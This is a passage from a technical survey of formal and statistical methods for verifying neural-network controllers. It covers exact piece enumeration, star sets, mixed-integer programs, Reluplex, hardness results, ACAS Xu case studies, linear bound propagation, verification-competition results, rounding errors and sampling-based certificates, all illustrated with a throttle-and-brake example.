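1. finds the lowest and highest pre-activation over the piece, which takes two linear programs;
2. keeps the piece whole if the neuron is always on or always off there, and otherwise cuts it along the plane where the pre-activation is zero;
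3. sets the neuron's output to zero wherever the neuron is off.

After the last layer, each piece has its own formula y = Mx + m. The lowest slack of constraint i on a piece is the minimum of aᵢᵀ(Mx + m) + bᵢ over that piece, which can be found by solving one more linear program.

The throttle-and-brake controller with the total capped at 0.95 had r* = −0.05. The engineers could fix it by adding a second layer that limits each pedal to 0.7. The first layer still computes h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x). The second layer copies both values and computes e₁ = ReLU(h₁ − 0.7) and e₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.7). The outputs are y₁ = h₁ − e₁ and y₂ = h₂ − e₂.

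The inputs run from −1 to 1. The pre-activation of h₁ is x, so the analyst cuts this interval at 0. The pre-activation of h₂ is −x, which has a constant sign on each half, so there is no further cut. In the second layer the two copies are never negative. On the right half, h₁ − 0.7 runs from −0.7 to 0.3, which forces a cut at x = 0.7, while h₂ − 0.7 is always negative. The left half is the mirror image. The network has six neurons and 64 conceivable on-off patterns, but only four pieces:

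| Piece | Output (y₁, y₂) | Lowest throttle slack | Lowest brake slack | Lowest slack on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 ≤ x ≤ −0.7 | (0, 0.7) | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| −0.7 ≤ x ≤ 0 | (0, −x) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.7 | (x, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 ≤ x ≤ 1 | (0.7, 0) | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The smallest of the twelve minima is 0.25, so r* = 0.25 and the repaired controller is safe.

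Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems*, write the same computation for a whole layer at once. Let the layer have weights W and constants c, and let Q be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The inputs v that produce this pattern satisfy

Q(Wv + c) ≥ 0 and −(I − Q)(Wv + c) ≥ 0,

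and their outputs are Q(Wv + c). If the inputs to the layer form a union of polytopes, so do the outputs, and the next layer can start from there. But their algorithm tries every pattern, and a layer of 50 neurons has 2⁵⁰ of them, about 10¹⁵. Splitting one neuron at a time avoids most of this work because it never visits a pattern that no input produces.

### Star sets

Each piece needs a description that survives many affine maps and many cuts. A list of inequalities on the outputs is a poor choice, because affine maps can make it much longer. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, store each piece as a star set instead:

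{v₀ + Vα : Fα + g ≥ 0}.

Here v₀ is a centre, the columns of V are directions, and the inequalities apply to the coefficients α rather than to the points themselves. Both operations are then cheap:

- A layer's affine map replaces v₀ with Wv₀ + c and V with WV. The inequalities stay the same.
- A cut aᵀv + b ≥ 0 adds one row, (aᵀV)α + (aᵀv₀ + b) ≥ 0. The centre and directions stay the same.

Turning a neuron off sets its entry of v₀ and its row of V to zero. In the pedal example, α can be the input x. On the right half, the first layer's outputs form the star with v₀ = (0, 0), the single direction (1, 0) and the constraint 0 ≤ α ≤ 1. The cut at the limiter adds the constraint α − 0.7 ≥ 0.

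A star gains at most one row per neuron. With N neurons and p inequalities on the inputs, the worst case is 2ᴺ stars of N + p rows each. The number of coefficients never grows, so the linear programs for a deep layer have no more variables than those for the first.

Because α still refers to the original inputs, the analyst can also trace unsafe outputs back to the inputs that cause them. If part of a star lies outside the safe set, the same inequalities on α describe exactly those inputs. Tran and colleagues tried this on an aircraft network with a requirement they had altered so that it would fail. The outputs formed 421 stars, of which 60 reached the unsafe region, and assembling all the unsafe inputs from them took about a second. Random simulation can often find a single counterexample easily, as they point out, but it can't produce the complete set.

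### Mixed-integer programs

Listing every piece is wasteful if most of them are nowhere near the edge of the safe set. An alternative is to put the whole network into one optimisation problem and leave the choice of on-off pattern to a solver. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give the encoding. Let p be a neuron's pre-activation, h its output, and l and u known bounds with l ≤ p ≤ u. If l ≥ 0 the neuron is always on and h = p. If u ≤ 0 it is always off and h = 0. Otherwise the neuron is undecided and gets a binary variable z, with

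h ≥ 0, h ≥ p, h ≤ u·z, h ≤ p − l(1 − z), z ∈ {0, 1}.

When z = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ p, which together with h ≥ p gives h = p. When z = 0, the third becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0 and p cannot be positive. Minimising aᵢᵀy + bᵢ for each i, subject to these inequalities, gives r*. For the limiter on the throttle, p lies between −0.7 and 0.3, so the last two inequalities are h ≤ 0.3z and h ≤ p + 0.7(1 − z).

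The solver fixes some of the binary variables and solves a linear program in which the others may take any value between 0 and 1. If even this looser problem cannot beat the best answer so far, the solver discards every pattern with those fixed values. Tight bounds l and u matter a great deal because they settle more neurons in advance and make the linear programs more accurate. Tjeng and colleagues start with fast interval arithmetic and use linear programming only for neurons whose sign is still undecided. On one classifier of handwritten digits, their verifier took 3.5 seconds per image on average, compared with 58 seconds when they computed the bounds over all possible images rather than just the permitted changes to the image being checked.

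Their method handled networks with over 100,000 ReLU units because the permitted inputs were tiny regions around single images, where most units never switch, which rules out most of the possible patterns. For one digit classifier, whose inputs could change by up to 0.1 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, they found a misclassified image near 4.38% of the test images and proved that none existed near the rest. A controller that must be safe over a wide range of speeds and distances has many more units that can switch, so the number of units is a poor guide to how hard the proof will be.

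### Reluplex

A satisfiability solver determines whether any permitted input produces an output that breaks constraint i. To find r*, the analyst can check whether any slack falls below a number t, and narrow down t by bisection.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, built such a solver by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, one for its pre-activation and one for its output, and lets them disagree for a while. The network in their worked example has the same two hidden units as the throttle and brake, with the sum of the two as its output. The question is whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. The algorithm starts with every variable at 0 and repairs one violation at a time:

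1. The output is too low, so the algorithm raises it to 0.5. To keep the sum correct, it also sets the output of the first unit to 0.5.
2. That unit now has pre-activation 0 and output 0.5, which is not what a ReLU does. The algorithm raises the pre-activation to 0.5.
3. The input must equal this pre-activation, so it becomes 0.5.
4. The second unit's pre-activation becomes −0.5. Its output is already 0, as it should be.

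Every condition now holds, and the answer is x = 0.5. The algorithm never had to consider a neuron's two states separately. Reluplex branches on a neuron only after repairing it five times. After each branch it tightens the bounds on other variables, and Katz and colleagues often found that branching on about 10% of the neurons settled all the others. When a branch leads to a contradiction, the solver identifies the earlier choice that caused it and can undo several choices at once.

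They compared Reluplex with Gurobi, a commercial mixed-integer solver, on eight simple queries about aircraft networks. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Gurobi answered three almost immediately and reached the four-hour limit on the other five. These results don't show that mixed-integer programming is slower in general, because the Gurobi encoding used one very large constant in place of the bounds l and u. Tjeng and colleagues later used mixed-integer programming with tight bounds and were a hundred to a thousand times faster than Reluplex on digit classifiers.

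### How hard the problem is

Deciding whether a ReLU network has an unsafe output is NP-complete. This means that a correct "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and that a fast algorithm for this problem would give fast algorithms for many other problems for which none is known. Katz and colleagues gave the original argument, and *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) fixed gaps in its proofs of both claims.

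Katz and colleagues had proposed the unsafe input itself as the short proof, but they did not show that such an input exists with a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange use the on-off pattern instead. Once the pattern is known, the input can be found by solving a linear program, and standard results limit how many digits it needs. Their argument also shows that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU units is bounded.

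The hardness proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "p or q or r". Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and each clause becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r),

which is 1 if any of the three is true and 0 if all are false. All the clauses hold when these values add up to the number of clauses. However, an input of ⅓ for each of p, q and r also gives 1, so the network needs extra units to exclude fractions. Katz and colleagues added ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for each input x and required it to lie between 0 and ε. But at x = 0.5 this sum is 0, so the condition excludes nothing. Requiring the sum to equal ε works, since for small ε only x = 0 and x = 1 achieve it. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains hard with one hidden layer and one output.

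Exact verification can stay hard even after small random noise is added to a network's weights, so hard cases do not all depend on delicate coincidences that real networks would lack. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows this with networks built from logic puzzles in which either every clause can hold or at least a tenth must fail. The gap between the two cases and the total effect of the noise both grow in proportion to the network, but the gap stays larger when the noise has standard deviation 2⁻¹¹. An exact verifier that ran in polynomial time on average over such noise, for every starting network, would therefore give an efficient randomized algorithm for NP-complete problems, which most complexity theorists think impossible. The theorem concerns networks that an adversary picks, and trained networks may well be easier.

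A positive result comes from Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*. They consider shallow networks, which have one hidden layer, and hold everything fixed except the number of neurons N: the number of inputs d, the number of outputs, the input polytope and the safe set. Each neuron switches on or off along one plane in the input space, and N planes in d dimensions create at most

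C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d)

regions, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k planes out of N. For fixed d this grows like Nᵈ/d!, so solving one linear program per region and constraint takes polynomial time. With 300 neurons and five inputs there are at most 20 billion regions, compared with 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) on-off patterns.

They prove a similar result for two-level lattice networks, which compute a list of affine functions, take the minimum within each of several groups, and then take the maximum of those minima. The algorithm again runs in time polynomial in the size of the network. But converting a deep network to a lattice network first doesn't always avoid the difficulty, because some deep networks have exponentially many affine pieces and would become exponentially larger.

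This is consistent with NP-completeness because Ferlez and Shoukry fix the number of inputs, whereas the hardness proof uses one input per logical variable, so the number of inputs grows with the problem. The running time of Ferlez and Shoukry's algorithms is exponential in the number of inputs.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* proves that the verification problem is NP-hard even with a single input when the number of layers is unrestricted. For a network with d inputs and k hidden layers of at most n neurons, the number of linear pieces grows at most like n^(kd). The paper also shows that, if the exponential time hypothesis holds, enumerating these pieces is close to the best possible method in the worst case. For the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, n^(kd) is about 10⁵¹.

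### The ACAS Xu networks

The developers of ACAS Xu first stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which worried them because certified aircraft hardware has limited memory. They replaced the table with 45 networks that take less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network covers one combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude band. Each has five inputs: the distance ρ to the intruder, the angle θ at which it appears, its relative heading ψ, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right.

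Developers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations covers every input to a continuous function. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote ten requirements as inequalities. The fifth says that if an intruder is close and approaching from the left, the network must advise a strong right turn. It applies to inputs with

250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400, 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4, −3.141592 ≤ ψ ≤ −3.136592, 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 400, 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 400,

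in feet, radians and feet per second. The safe set has one row, yⱼ − y_SR ≥ 0, for each of the other four advisories j, where y_SR is the score for a strong right turn. Reluplex proved this for one network in 5.4 hours, after 58,914 branches.

The times for other requirements varied widely. Checking the cap of 1500 on the score for "clear of conflict" took Reluplex an average of 2.7 hours per network on 41 networks, and it ran out of time on the other four. The third requirement, that the network never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and closing, took an average of 11 minutes per network. Reluplex never finished checking the seventh requirement, which covers nearly the whole input range.

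Tran and colleagues ran their exact star method on some of the same queries, and compared it with an older method that stores the pieces as ordinary polyhedra. They gave both methods 90 processor cores, while Reluplex can use only one. All the properties in this table hold:

| Requirement | Network | Reluplex | Polyhedra | Star sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: score for "clear of conflict" at most 1500 | 1,1 | 5,986 s | over 1 hour | 1,481 s |
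| 2: "clear of conflict" never the worst option | 5,1 | 1,097 s | over 1 hour | 18 s |
| 3: never "clear of conflict" with an intruder closing head-on | 2,8 | 653 s | 1,153 s | 31 s |
| 3: the same | 5,7 | 42 s | 275 s | 8 s |

The star method was about 19 times as fast as Reluplex on average, mostly because it ran on more cores. On a single core, it took 790 seconds on the third query in the table, slightly longer than Reluplex. It was more than 70 times as fast as the polyhedra method, which is a fairer comparison because both ran on the same hardware.

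*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that gives current tools 116 seconds to answer each of 186 such queries about the ACAS Xu networks. Two of the competing tools, NNV and nnenum, still use star sets, but the leading ones mostly combine fast bounds with branching. Tran and colleagues had already found that bounds can save a lot of time. A version of their method that encloses undecided neurons instead of splitting them proved 16 of 17 safe cases in 6 to 14 seconds each, on one core.

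### Reading a proof or a counterexample

Reluplex's proof of the fifth requirement covers every input in the stated box, but the box is narrow. The intruder's heading varies by only 0.005 radians, about a third of a degree, and the proof doesn't apply to an intruder 401 feet away or to the other 44 networks.

When a proof fails, the engineers get a specific input they can run through the network. For the eighth requirement, which limits the advisories when the aircraft are far apart vertically, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. A counterexample can also reveal a problem with the requirement. The second requirement failed on 35 networks because they tend to repeat the previous advisory even when the intruder is far away, and the developers decided this was acceptable.

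The lookup table is also an imperfect standard. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) checks requirements from earlier work on the networks against an exact, compressed copy of the original tables, and finds genuine violations. A network that provably meets a requirement the table violates must therefore differ from the table it was trained to imitate, and someone still has to decide which is right. Proofs about single advisories also leave out the movement of the aircraft. Bak and Tran included it in their analysis and found the early prototype unsafe.

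Finally, the mathematics assumes exact real numbers, but computers round. Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic for speed. It checks the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recomputes its equations if the error exceeds 10⁻⁶, but Katz and colleagues say this does not guarantee a correct answer. Rounding also affects counterexamples. In the 2025 competition, some inputs broke a requirement on one machine but not on another, and the organisers published a second ranking that allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

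One response is to verify the network as a program, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests general software verifiers on this task with a 900-second limit. Some returned wrong verdicts, nearly always within the first few seconds, and more than half of the inconclusive runs timed out.

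## Proof by certified lower bounds

Exact methods often compute more than a safety proof needs. If a controller's worst slack is 0.2, showing that it is at least 0.1 is enough to prove safety and can take much less computation. An enclosure of the outputs gives such a certified lower bound on r*, and how close the bound is to r* depends on how the analyst builds the enclosure.

### Intervals

The cheapest enclosure keeps one lower and one upper limit for every neuron. Suppose the inputs to a layer lie between l and u, and the layer has weights W and constants c. Its pre-activations then lie between

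W⁺l + W⁻u + c and W⁺u + W⁻l + c,

where W⁺ keeps the positive entries of W and W⁻ the negative ones. ReLU never decreases, so the analyst applies it to both limits and moves on to the next layer. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

For the original throttle and brake, with the total capped at 1.2, these limits put each pedal between 0 and 1. This is the square that gave a bound of 1.2 − 2 = −0.8, when the true level is 0.2. It allows full throttle and full brake together because the limits don't include the constraint that both pedals depend on the same x.

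This kind of error can compound from layer to layer. Suppose one layer turns a and b, each between −1 and 1, into a + b and a − b, and the next restores a and b by taking half the sum and half the difference. Large constants keep every ReLU unit on, and later weights subtract them. The interval limits are −2 and 2 after both layers, so the final interval is twice as wide as the true range. Ten such pairs of layers still copy the input exactly, but they widen the computed range by a factor of 1,024.

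### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation keeps affine functions of the input instead of plain numbers. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how it works in α,β-CROWN, a verifier built on a series of methods that began with one called CROWN. Let p be a neuron's pre-activation, with l ≤ p ≤ u, and h its output. If the neuron is always on or always off, h is already affine in p. If l < 0 < u, two lines enclose it:

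αp ≤ h ≤ u(p − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line is the chord that joins the two ends of the ReLU graph.

To bound a slack aᵀy + b, the algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. At each ReLU unit it replaces h with the lower line if h has a positive coefficient, and with the chord if the coefficient is negative. Affine layers need no approximation. At the input, the slack is at least gᵀx + k for some vector g and number k. If x lies in a box, l ≤ x ≤ u, the minimum of this function is

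(g⁺)ᵀl + (g⁻)ᵀu + k.

No solver is necessary, because each input simply goes to its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and to its upper limit otherwise.

In the slack 1.2 − y₁ − y₂, both pedals have negative coefficients, so the algorithm uses the chords (1 + x)/2 for the throttle and (1 − x)/2 for the brake. Because both chords are functions of the same x, it cancels when they are added. The chords sum to 1, which gives a lower bound of 0.2, the exact minimum of the slack.

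The lower bound on the throttle slack, y₁ + 0.5, depends on α because the algorithm uses the lower line αx here. The bound is 0.5 with α = 0 and −0.5 with α = 1. Any α gives a valid bound, so α,β-CROWN adjusts each neuron's α by gradient ascent to raise the bound.

A single pass takes about as much computation as one backpropagation pass in training. However, constructing the lines requires limits l and u for every neuron, and the simple method that gives the tightest limits runs a separate backward pass for each one. For an ACAS Xu network with 300 neurons, that means hundreds of passes, which a graphics processor can run in batches.

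The bounds are no longer exact for the repaired controller, which limits each pedal to 0.7 and has a cap of 0.95 on the total. Its true worst level is 0.25, but the best linear bound is −0.05. At x = 0 the two chords allow half throttle and half brake together. Neither pedal exceeds 0.7, so the limiters have no effect and the total is 1.

A linear program like those Anderson and colleagues use keeps both lower lines, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ p, at every neuron and lets a solver choose between them. This is slower and sometimes gives a tighter bound. It does no better in this example, because it still permits half throttle with half brake.

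Linear bounds can also enclose functions other than ReLU. Where a sine curve bends downwards, Li and colleagues use a chord as the lower bound and a tangent as the upper bound. For a product xy, they use the planes that touch its surface along the edges of the box. α,β-CROWN can therefore handle networks like the power-grid one.

### Quadratic constraints

A ReLU unit satisfies h ≥ 0, h ≥ p and h(h − p) = 0, and these conditions determine h exactly. Fazlyab and colleagues developed a method that uses such quadratic conditions directly. Kishida (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, restates it before extending it to tail risks. Let v be the vector that lists the input, every neuron's output and the number 1. The solver looks for matrices P and Q, describing the permitted inputs and the ReLU units, such that

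M_in(P) + M_mid(Q) + M_out(S) ⪯ 0.

The matrix S encodes the requirement, and M ⪯ 0 means that vᵀMv is never positive. When v comes from an actual run of the network, the first two terms of vᵀMv are nonnegative, so the third must be zero or negative, which is the requirement. Finding P and Q means solving a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose constraints include matrix inequalities such as M ⪯ 0.

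For the throttle and brake, the proof is short enough to write out:

1 − y₁ − y₂ = (y₁ − x/2 − ½)² + (y₂ + x/2 − ½)² + ½(1 − x²).

This holds because y₁² = xy₁ and y₂² = −xy₂. Every term on the right is nonnegative when x is between −1 and 1, so the total is at most 1 and the slack is at least 0.2.

On the repaired controller, each neuron's own conditions again give a lower bound of at most −0.05. A certificate of this type must also hold on average over any random mixture of values that satisfies the conditions on average. One such mixture sets x to 1 or −1 with equal probability, with both limiters wrongly stuck at zero. The average throttle before the limiter is 0.5, below 0.7, so a limiter output of zero satisfies the conditions on average, and the average total is 1.

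Conditions that link pairs of neurons can exclude this mixture. For example, ReLU's output never changes faster than its input, so outputs h and h′ with pre-activations p and p′ satisfy (h − h′)² ≤ (h − h′)(p − p′). The mixture violates this inequality for the first throttle unit and its limiter, where the left side averages 0.5 and the right side 0.35.

These links require a lot of computation. The matrices have one row for each input and neuron, plus one, which is 306 rows for an ACAS Xu network. According to Kishida, the number of multipliers grows linearly with the layer widths if each neuron has only its own conditions, and quadratically if the analyst also links pairs of neurons. Li and colleagues write that semidefinite methods make little use of graphics processors and typically scale poorly.

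### Branch and bound

Splitting the input range can tighten a loose bound. If the analyst splits the input range for the throttle and brake at x = 0, the brake is zero on the right half and the throttle is zero on the left. Interval bounds then give a slack of at least 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 on each half, and this bound is exact.

Anderson and colleagues prove that splitting never loosens the linear-program bound for networks with one layer, and say the result extends to deeper ones. They also show that the error shrinks to zero as the parts get smaller, and that a well-chosen finite partition removes it.

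The repaired controller shows how the type of bound affects the number of splits. On the right half its slack is 0.95 − x + e₁, where e₁ = ReLU(x − 0.7) is the amount the limiter removes. The lower line with α = 1 gives e₁ ≥ x − 0.7, so the slack is at least 0.25, which is again the exact minimum. Interval bounds still fail on this half. Even between 0.7 and 1, where the network is affine, they combine the largest throttle with the smallest reduction and give −0.05. On a subinterval of [0.7, 1] with width w, the interval bound is 0.25 − w, so one more cut is enough to make it positive.

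Li and colleagues describe the usual order of work in α,β-CROWN for control problems:

1. Search for a counterexample by following the gradient of the slack downhill from many starting points.
2. If that fails, compute linear bounds over the whole input box, and stop if they prove the requirement.
3. Otherwise, cut the box in two and bound each half. Discard the parts with a positive bound, cut the others again, and keep looking for counterexamples in them.

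The process ends when no parts remain, when a search finds a counterexample, or when time runs out, in which case the answer is "unknown". A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of parts at once.

A simple rule for choosing the cut is to halve the longest side of the box. Cutting along the input with the largest |gᵢ|(uᵢ − lᵢ), the one that moves the linear bound most, often works better.

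Splitting the input box also helps with obstacles. If a robot may pass a square on either side, none of the four inequalities for the square's sides holds over the whole box. The verifier can still discard a part of the box as soon as at least one of them holds throughout that part, and different parts can use different inequalities.

Splitting the input box suits controllers with few inputs. Halving each input's range once gives 32 boxes for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but 2³⁰⁷² for a small colour image. When there are many inputs, α,β-CROWN instead splits on neurons, assuming in one branch that a neuron is on and in the other that it is off. The β in its name refers to multipliers that bring these assumptions into the linear bounds.

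Neuron splitting makes such a verifier complete for ReLU networks. A network has finitely many on-off patterns, and a linear program checks each one exactly, so the search must end in a proof or a counterexample.

Cutting the input box gives a slightly weaker guarantee, because some boxes always straddle a plane where a neuron switches. The bounds converge to r*, so enough cuts will settle the question if r* is nonzero, but the process may never stop if r* is zero. For sines and products, no finite set of cuts removes the error entirely.

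### The verification competitions

Researchers have compared these tools every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Kaulen and colleagues report that seven tools competed in 2025, after an eighth team withdrew, on 16 regular and 9 additional benchmarks. Each problem consisted of a network, a requirement and a time limit, and the time limits for each benchmark totaled at most six hours. All tools ran on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and a timeout scored nothing. The tool with the most points on each benchmark received a score of 100, and the others were scaled proportionally.

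α,β-CROWN won with 1,566.9 points out of a possible 1,600. It was followed by NeuralSAT, which combines bounds with techniques from logic solvers, and PyRAT, which uses zonotopes (symmetric polytopes that are cheap to push through a network). This table shows how many problems they solved on the benchmarks closest to control, along with the star-set tool NNV. A dash means that the results list no entry for the tool.

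| Benchmark in 2025 | Problems | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories | 186 | 186 | 186 | 185 | 110 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 41 |
| Safety certificates for nine control tasks | 12 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 80 | 80 | – | – | – |
| Power-grid constraints | 69 | 63 | – | 39 | 17 |

In the regular track, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 problems, and all 124 that it did not solve involved image classifiers. The control networks were much smaller. The quadrotor benchmark, for example, has 275 parameters and six inputs, and it covers one stability condition rather than a simulated flight.

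The 2026 competition was larger, with 13 tools and 3,618 problems. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the 116-second limit. On the safety certificates, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT each solved all 12, and PyRAT solved 11, up from 8.

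SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, gives an idea of how much branching contributes. It searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds with tuned α values, but it never branches. On ACAS Xu, it proved 54 of the 139 requirements that hold and found 38 of the 47 violations. On the safety certificates, it found all six violations but proved none of the six requirements that hold.

Timeouts remain common for image networks, even those trained to be easy to verify. In tests for a new benchmark, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 problems from six such classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. For the worst network, it timed out on 14% of the problems.

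Some tools also gave wrong answers. SobolBox estimates the range of the outputs by sampling and optimisation, so its report that a requirement holds is a well-informed guess. In 2025 it had 55 incorrect results under the strict rule for accepting counterexamples and 437 under the rule that allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

Tools designed to be sound also produced wrong results. Each of the 50 problems in one 2025 benchmark contained a hidden counterexample, yet NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 of the problems and CORA, another zonotope tool, for 18. The strict ranking credited both tools for these false proofs, while the tolerant one penalised them. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its developers had an advantage because they had proposed the benchmark.

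In 2026 the organisers counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, one for α,β-CROWN, and none for PyRAT or Vibecheck. Agate had 955, which its developer partly blames on a late bug that garbled its counterexamples. Garbled counterexamples are less dangerous than a false proof. A false proof is the worst outcome for an engineer who relies on a single tool, because the engineer sees no counterexample to contradict it.

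### Rounding errors

Rounding causes two problems for these bounds, as it does for exact proofs. The verifier may round its calculations and report a bound that is slightly too high, and the deployed network's outputs may differ from those of the mathematical function in the proof.

The order of floating-point operations can change the result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which equals 1 but comes out as 0 in double precision, because 2⁵³ + 1 has no exact representation and rounds down to 2⁵³. Subtracting first gives 1.

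Someone could exploit this to hide a fault from a verifier. Suppose a few extra neurons in the throttle-and-brake network compute that expression, q, and add 2(1 − q) to the throttle. In real arithmetic q = 1, so the throttle doesn't change and r* is still 0.2. On a computer that evaluates q from left to right, q = 0, so the throttle increases by 2 and the worst slack on the total becomes −1.8. A correct proof about the network in real arithmetic would not apply to the network running in the car.

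Ordinary rounding errors are usually far smaller, and a positive safety level can allow for them. If every deployed output is within η of its exact value, the slack aᵀy + b changes by at most η times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of a. This bound is 2η for the cap on the total, so a certified level of 0.2 covers an error of up to 0.1 in each pedal. But the engineers need a proven value of η for the actual hardware and software, and in the example with the hidden neurons η is 2.

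The same network can give different results on different runs. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check neural-network computations run by someone else, attributes this to changes in the order of additions, in how software merges operations and in scheduling. It also cites demonstrations that a proof in real arithmetic can certify a network that fails when run in floating point. Some libraries make runs reproducible, but this slows them considerably and takes a lot of engineering effort.

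Tool developers have dealt with only part of this. A verifier can account for rounding errors in its own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers say it is sound under floating-point arithmetic, but their 2026 description limits this claim to CPUs, and they entered it in competition that year on a machine with a GPU. α,β-CROWN can run in 64-bit rather than 32-bit precision, which reduces rounding errors but doesn't eliminate them.

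The 2026 organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. The old tolerance had in effect altered the problem, so one tool could prove a requirement, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Now the input must satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organisers run the network in one fixed software environment. If the output violates the requirement only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that reported the counterexample still earns its points, but the result cannot count against a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed environment also rounds, so no such rule can settle the closest cases independently of the software.

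Developers catch some errors by testing the verifiers. ACT, another 2026 entrant, runs sample inputs through the network and checks that the results fall within its computed bounds. One benchmark consists of 100 logic puzzles with known answers, encoded as networks. In 2025, SobolBox got 33 of them wrong, while α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA solved all 100. The organisers eventually want to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. This would expose faulty reasoning in a verifier, but a proof would cover the deployed controller only if it modelled the arithmetic that the controller uses.

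## Statistical certificates from random samples

Testing a controller only requires running it, whereas a proof has to account for every operation in it, including how the computer rounds. For example, the throttle-and-brake network with hidden neurons that exploit rounding adds 2 to the throttle every time it runs on the car's computer, so a single test on that computer exposes it.

Tests cover only finitely many inputs, so they can't establish the worst-case level r*. But if the inputs are random and engineers can sample tests from the same distribution, a modest number of tests gives a guarantee about the probabilistic level r̄(ε), the largest level that a random output reaches with probability at least 1 − ε.

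### The lowest sampled level

The simplest version takes four steps:

1. Choose a tolerance ε, the accepted chance of a low-level output, and a failure probability δ, the accepted chance of issuing a false certificate.
2. Draw N independent inputs from the distribution of X.
3. Run the network on each and compute the safety level of each output.
4. Report the lowest of these levels, r̂.

The certificate states that r̂ ≤ r̄(ε). If it is false, all N samples had levels above r̄(ε). For any r above r̄(ε), a random output reaches level r with probability less than 1 − ε, by the definition of r̄. Letting r fall towards r̄(ε) shows that a random output exceeds r̄(ε) with probability at most 1 − ε. The samples are independent, so all N exceed it with probability at most (1 − ε)^N. The engineers therefore need

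(1 − ε)^N ≤ δ.

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this takes 110 samples, regardless of the network's size or its number of inputs and outputs.

The required number of samples, N, depends much more strongly on ε than on δ. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, point out that N grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so an engineer can make δ practically zero. Lowering δ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ raises N here from 110 to 219, whereas lowering ε by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many samples.

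Suppose the throttle-and-brake controller has its original cap of 1.2 on the total, and every x between −1 and 1 is equally likely. Then r* = 0.2 and r̄(0.1) = 0.3. The largest |x| among 110 samples is about 0.99 on average, so the method typically reports a level of about 0.21. It reports more than 0.3 only if every sample has |x| < 0.9, which has probability 0.9¹¹⁰, or about 9 in a million. The condition on N is therefore exact in this example.

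### When a few samples fail

With the cap at 0.95, r* = −0.05 but r̄(0.1) = 0.05, so the controller meets the probabilistic requirement. The lowest of 110 samples will almost never show this, because one input in twenty breaks the cap and the chance that 110 samples include no such input is 0.95¹¹⁰, about 0.35%.

The remedy is to draw more samples and ignore the worst few. Suppose the engineers discard the k lowest levels and report the next one. This is a false certificate only if at most k samples have levels of r̄(ε) or less. Each sample has at least an ε chance of being that low, so the condition on N becomes

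Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ δ.

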